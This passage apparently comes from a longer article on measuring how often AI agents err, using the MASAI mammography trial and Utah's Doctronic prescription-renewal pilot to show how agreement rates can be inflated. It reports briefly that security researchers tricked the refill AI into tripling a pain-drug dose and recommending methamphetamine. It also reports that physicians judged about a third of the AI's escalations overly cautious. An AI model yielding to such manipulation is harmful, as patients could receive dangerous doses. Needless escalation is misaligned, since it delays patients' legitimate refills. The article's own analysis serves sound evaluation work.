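Suppose an agent makes harmful errors on 0.1% of routine cases and 10% of unusual ones. If 1% of the sample is unusual, the overall error rate is 0.2%. If the company gives the agent work in which 5% of cases are unusual, the rate rises to 0.6%, although the agent hasn't changed. A sample of 250 cases would contain only two or three unusual ones, so the company could easily miss the higher error rate on unusual cases.

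Removing review can change the mix of cases. Staff may stop picking out strange invoices before they reach the agent. Managers may extend the agent to another department because it did well in the first. Fraudsters may learn that no person checks invoices below a certain amount.

If a company reports errors separately for each type of case, it can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of cases changes. This doesn't help with types of cases that the sample didn't include. The company can keep checking a small random sample after it removes routine review. Otherwise, it will hear mainly about the errors that lead to complaints, which brings back verification bias.

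### Correcting for the judges with known-answer cases

Seeding the reviewer's queue with known-answer cases, as described earlier, can show how often the reviewer is wrong. The company can use the results to correct the observed rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Choi and colleagues apply it to human judges who mark a model's answers as right or wrong. They write it in terms of the model's accuracy. Rewritten for the error rate, it is

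e_A = (R − f) / (c − f),

where R is the share of the agent's decisions that the reviewer rejects, f is the share of *correct* decisions that the reviewer rejects, and c is the share of *wrong* decisions that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose the reviewer rejects 60 of 1,000 decisions, or 6%, and had rejected 2% of correct decisions and 80% of wrong ones on cases with known answers. The agent's estimated error rate is then (6% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 5.1%. If the reviewer were equally likely to misjudge correct and wrong decisions, this formula would be the same as the earlier correction that assumes independent errors.

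The formula has an important advantage over that correction if the known-answer cases are real decisions by the agent, because the reviewer's catch rate, c, then already reflects any tendency to make the same mistakes as the agent. Choi and colleagues require known-answer cases to be representative of correct and wrong decisions in the work under evaluation. If the company plants obvious errors instead, c will be too high and the estimated error rate too low. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of the agent's real ones, for example, the true error rate would be 10.5%, about twice the estimate.

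The method rests on several other assumptions. Someone has to know the right answers to the known-answer cases. The reviewer has to treat those cases the same way as ordinary ones, which is unlikely if the reviewer can tell them apart. When a company samples groups of cases separately, as with the confidence groups, the reviewer's error rates have to be the same in every group. The reviewer also has to reject wrong decisions more often than correct ones, or a rejection would not be evidence of an error.

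The known-answer cases also add uncertainty. Suppose the company measured the reviewer on 200 correct and 200 wrong decisions. Choi and colleagues' approximation then gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 8% for the agent's error rate. If the reviewer judged a million ordinary decisions instead of 1,000, the interval would still run from about 3% to 7.5%, because the company would be no more certain about the reviewer's error rates.

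Most of that remaining uncertainty comes from the reviewer's false alarms. The agent is usually right, so a small mistake in estimating f affects many decisions. If f were really 3% instead of 2%, the estimated error rate would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. The problem gets worse as harmful errors get rarer, and the company can't reliably measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000 this way if its reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of good decisions. It is better to investigate every rejection, throw out the false alarms, and divide the number of confirmed errors by the catch rate. Here the company would confirm about 41 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 41/0.8 gives the same estimate of about 51.

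A company that can't afford 30,000 human reviews could use an AI judge and correct its results with the same formula. Choi and colleagues tested this with eight models that judged one another's answers. On a set of text questions, only 6 of 56 pairings needed fewer human labels to measure the judge's error rates than to check the answers directly. On a set of questions with images, none did. These comparisons left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge.

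An AI judge can be accurate overall and still be of little use in showing that harmful errors are rare. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but measuring the judge's error rates would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

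The researchers derived the correction for human judges mathematically but didn't test it on real reviewers. Their experiments used multiple-choice questions with exact answers, and many decisions companies give agents are less clear-cut.

### Waiting to see what happens

Researchers can sometimes wait for the consequences of a decision instead of relying on a reviewer's opinion. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system was used to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it and to help them find suspicious areas.

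The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next screening or within two years of the last one. If the AI and a radiologist both overlook a tumour, their agreement hides the mistake, but the tumour may later cause symptoms and be counted. Because the researchers assigned women at random, differences between the groups of patients are unlikely to explain the result.

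Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

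The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without, which implies about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. A trial of more than 100,000 people therefore produced only about 175 of the events that mattered most. The results are compatible with AI changing the rate of interval cancers by between a 35% fall and an 18% rise.

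Faster measures are available, but they measure something different. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Finding more cancers is encouraging, but some of the extra ones might have grown too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. Only the later count could show whether fewer women developed cancer after a clear result. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026. A company might replace its agent several times in three years, and evidence about an old version may not apply to the new one.

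Not every bad outcome is a mistake, either. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains that some interval cancers grow quickly after the screening and others don't show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. A count of interval cancers therefore overstates the number of cancers that a careful reader could have found. Separating the two kinds requires human judgement again, and these radiologists had the advantage of knowing that each woman had cancer.

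Comparing two randomly assigned groups avoids much of this problem, because unavoidable cancers should be about equally common in both. But the comparison applies only to the arrangement the researchers tested. The MASAI trial is good evidence for AI-supported screening with fewer readings, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so it doesn't show what would happen if the AI cleared women on its own.

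Many agent decisions also have consequences that nobody observes. If an agent wrongly holds a good payment, the supplier will probably complain, but if it pays a convincing fake invoice, the company may never find out. An incident count would then miss the more expensive of the two mistakes.

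## What do the agreement figures from Utah's AI prescription pilot show?

Since January 2026, an AI system called Doctronic has handled requests from Utah residents to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it *escalates* the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new prescription or change a treatment plan.

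Only licensed professionals can normally authorise a renewal. In October 2025, Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic for twelve months, with one possible extension. The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases:

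| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase 1 is an approval design, and the later phases are audits. The contract lists the "physician concordance rate", how often the AI and the reviewing physician agree, as a benchmark in every phase, but it sets no minimum. Moving to the next phase depends only on the number of patients. Read literally, the contract would let an AI that agreed with physicians half the time move to Phase 2 after 250 patients, although the office can demand more safeguards or end the agreement at any time.

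Press accounts describe the phases differently from the contract. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, where the contract requires a review of all of them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the limits of 250 and 1,000 requests to each group of medicines separately. The contract sorts the medicines into at least nine classes, so 250 requests in each would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could send a renewal on its own. The press accounts may reflect later changes, since the office's director can amend the plan in writing.

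The pilot has stayed in Phase 1 longer than the company expected. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare still described the pilot as in its first phase, and Nonalgorithmic's November account doesn't mention a change.

### The 500-case study

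Before the pilot began, the main evidence for the AI was a study in which the company's own scientists compared Doctronic with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. According to the contract, the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan "aligned" in 99.2%. Experts then reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI superior in 36.1% of them.

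That is about 35 of some 95 mismatches. The summary doesn't give separate counts for ties and for cases where the experts sided with the clinician among the other 60, so it doesn't show whether the AI or the clinician was right more often. The experts reviewed only mismatches, so they could not find cases where the AI and the clinician made the same wrong diagnosis.

The treatment figure is much higher, but it may reflect a lenient definition of alignment. Only about 4 of the 500 treatment plans failed to align, so in at least 90 cases the AI and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis but agreed on the treatment. This can be reasonable, since a doctor might treat two viral infections the same way, but it makes agreement on treatment weak evidence that the AI understood the case.

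The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care clinician decides what to do about a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a medicine that someone else prescribed still suits the patient. Even so, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the 99% figure convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the department later said the AI's "prescription recommendations" had matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases.

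### The first five months

Utah published the pilot's first results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

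These percentages are enough to reconstruct the two-by-two table. The version below shows 1,000 requests. It treats "overly cautious" as a vote to renew and a request for more information as a vote not to renew yet:

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

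Overall agreement is 848 in 1,000, or about 85%, and kappa is about 0.61. An AI that recommended every renewal would have agreed with the physicians 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

The 91% figure is the share of the AI's recommended renewals that physicians accepted. A regulator might also want to know how many of the requests that physicians would have stopped were stopped by the AI. Physicians would have stopped 258 requests, and the AI stopped 193 of those, or 75%. This is the AI's positive percent agreement with the physicians, where a positive case is a request that ought to go to a person. Working alone, the AI would have renewed a quarter of the prescriptions that its reviewers wanted to look into further.

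Neither news report gives the number of requests behind the percentages, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be about 86% to 94%.

### Too cautious or not cautious enough

The table contains 152 disagreements per 1,000 requests. The AI was more cautious than the physician in 87 and less cautious in 65. An unnecessary escalation uses a physician's time and makes the patient wait. An unsafe renewal could leave a patient taking a drug that is harming them. Delay can also do harm, because people who run out of medicine may stop taking it, but a patient whose request is escalated at least reaches someone who can renew the prescription.

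The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update about three months into the pilot, that Doctronic had rated each reported disagreement on a published scale of medical risk. The ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". They are somewhat reassuring, but the company rated its own system's disagreements, and cases in which the AI and the physician agreed received no rating.

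Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to the overly cautious decisions. This could raise both agreement and risk. Suppose the tuned AI renews half of the 87 requests it had escalated needlessly and a tenth of the 193 it had escalated correctly. Disagreements would fall from 152 to about 128, and overall agreement would rise from 85% to 87%. But the number of renewals that physicians would have stopped would rise from 65 to 84. The state seems aware of the danger. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, it welcomes caution in a new system and adds that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

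### How 91% became 97%

Doctronic now cites a higher figure, saying publicly that its results show 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. Fierce Healthcare reports a 97% figure from the May results, which is the share of AI-recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed a request when the first objected to the renewal. So out of every 100 renewals that the AI recommended, the first physician approved 91, the second approved 6 of the other 9, and both objected to 3.

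This is a one-sided form of discrepant analysis, so the agreement figure could only rise. Settling each objection by a coin flip would have raised it to about 95.5%. The procedure also resembles the "all" rule for combining reviewers, because a renewal counts against the AI only if both physicians object to it.

A second review of the approvals would probably have turned up more objections. Suppose the second physicians were as strict as the first, and so would have objected to 9 of the 100 renewals if they had seen them all. Three of those 9 are the renewals to which both physicians objected. The other 6 must then be among the 91 that the first physician approved. The result depends heavily on the rule:

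| A renewal counts as agreement if | Share of the AI's recommendations |
|---|---|
| the first physician approves | 91% |
| either physician approves | 97% |
| both physicians approve | about 85% |

The second review also makes the AI look much better at catching problems. In the reconstructed table, it would reduce the number of renewals that physicians wanted to stop from 65 to about 22. Positive percent agreement would rise from 75% to 90%, even though none of the AI's decisions changed.

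Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to expected disagreement between reviewers. That probably explains part of it, but the objections don't look random. If they were unrelated to the case, the second physician would have objected to only about 9% of the requests the first had objected to, and the combined figure would have been above 99%. The second physician objected to about a third of them. Some may have objected because they knew a colleague had. Unless that explains the whole overlap, the physicians were noticing something real in these cases.

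The second opinion also did not settle who was right. When a physician asks for a blood test before renewing a drug, the test can answer the physician's question. In the 97% figure, however, the disagreement counts as resolved if a second physician would have renewed the drug without the test.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is plausible for the recommended renewals. On the assumption above, two physicians would agree on about 88% of them, close to the 91% agreement between the first physician and the AI. But the published figures can't confirm it, because they include second opinions only for cases where the first physician objected.

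### What the reviewers could not see

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, so the company being evaluated supplied the judges. The physicians may have been conscientious, but they knew what the AI had recommended when they made their judgments, and they relied on information it had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something important, or the patient gave a wrong answer, the physician would usually have had no way of knowing.

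The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes much of the missing information. It compares the pharmacy database with a patient's full health record, which may contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. The database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but it may still list a drug as active after a hospital doctor has told the patient to stop taking it. The AI asks patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but a patient who has had a test may not know what the result means for the dose.

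Metformin, a common diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, shows how this affects the agreement rate. According to the memorandum, a blood test of kidney function is relevant to its use. Suppose that test would have ruled out renewal for one in fifty of the patients the AI and the physician both approved. The AI would then have made 13 dangerous mistakes per 1,000 requests, all counted as agreement. A second physician reading the same file would probably have approved those renewals too.

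The office considered requiring access to a health record, or a free video appointment if the patient preferred, before any renewal. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic would encourage patients to choose one of these and record the reason if they declined. One of its reasons was that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes a recent blood test on file for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory values for three drugs that prevent blood clots. Nonalgorithmic names two more drugs on the list that need blood tests for safe use.

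The memorandum's other main argument is that holding Doctronic to a higher standard would demand more of the AI than of several human alternatives. Busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from the dispensing record. The memorandum concedes that the argument is "not a complete defense", because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot also concerns long-term illness, where the missing records matter most. The argument would be stronger with a measured error rate for ordinary renewals, but the pilot has no comparison group of patients who renewed in the usual way.

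### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office in April, asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, the board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that without one a patient may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, objects to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It points out that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse.

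High agreement on the AI's files doesn't resolve this objection. The board and the college worry about what a physician would learn by assessing the patient, while Doctronic's reviewers mostly judged whether the AI had drawn a reasonable conclusion from what the patient told it. Both sides could be right, because the AI may handle its file about as well as a physician would even if the file is inadequate.

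The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied to the board that the agreement was a controlled test and that a physician was reviewing every refill in Phase 1. This was a good reason not to fear immediate harm, but it is a weaker argument for the later phases, in which a physician reviews a renewal only after the pharmacy has received it, if at all. The office has since formed a joint working group with the board and removed a drug for irregular heartbeat from the list. Doctronic defends the pilot by pointing to the harm done when people can't get their medicine. Its other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting the prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem.

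Axios reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a patient's dose of a pain drug and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards block controlled drugs and greatly limit the danger to typical users. The agreement figures don't help settle how serious this danger is, because they come from ordinary renewal requests, not attempts to deceive the AI.

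### Later figures and the outside review

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published them in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter at most. This is far below the 72% of cases in which it recommended renewal in the earlier results. Some requests may have ended before the AI reached a recommendation, for instance because the patient gave up or the medicine wasn't on the list. In that case, the agreement figures describe only the requests that got through the earlier steps.

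In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If these came from the completed requests, they made up more than 2% of them, which is consistent with the 3% outside the 97% figure. Doctronic also reports no adverse events. But for at least most of this period, physicians checked renewals before they went out and could stop the AI's mistakes, so the safety record is for the AI and physicians together. Even if Doctronic heard about every patient who came to harm, 600 renewals without harm would not rule out a harm rate of 1 in 200.

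According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians have begun an outside review of the company's figures for the state, which has not appointed an official auditor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah added three pilots in October, one of which involves first prescriptions for acne and not just renewals.

The volunteers can correct for the company's choice of judges, and if they include a random sample of approvals, they could also estimate how often physicians object to renewals that a colleague approved. But they can't find a dangerous blood test result if they read only the AI's file. For patients who agree to share their health records, a physician could look for such cases by deciding each request from the AI's file and then again with the full record. The share of approvals that the physician reversed would show how often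 the file left out something that changed the decision. This would still miss patients who have no regular doctor and so no recent record to share, though they are among the people the pilot is most meant to help.
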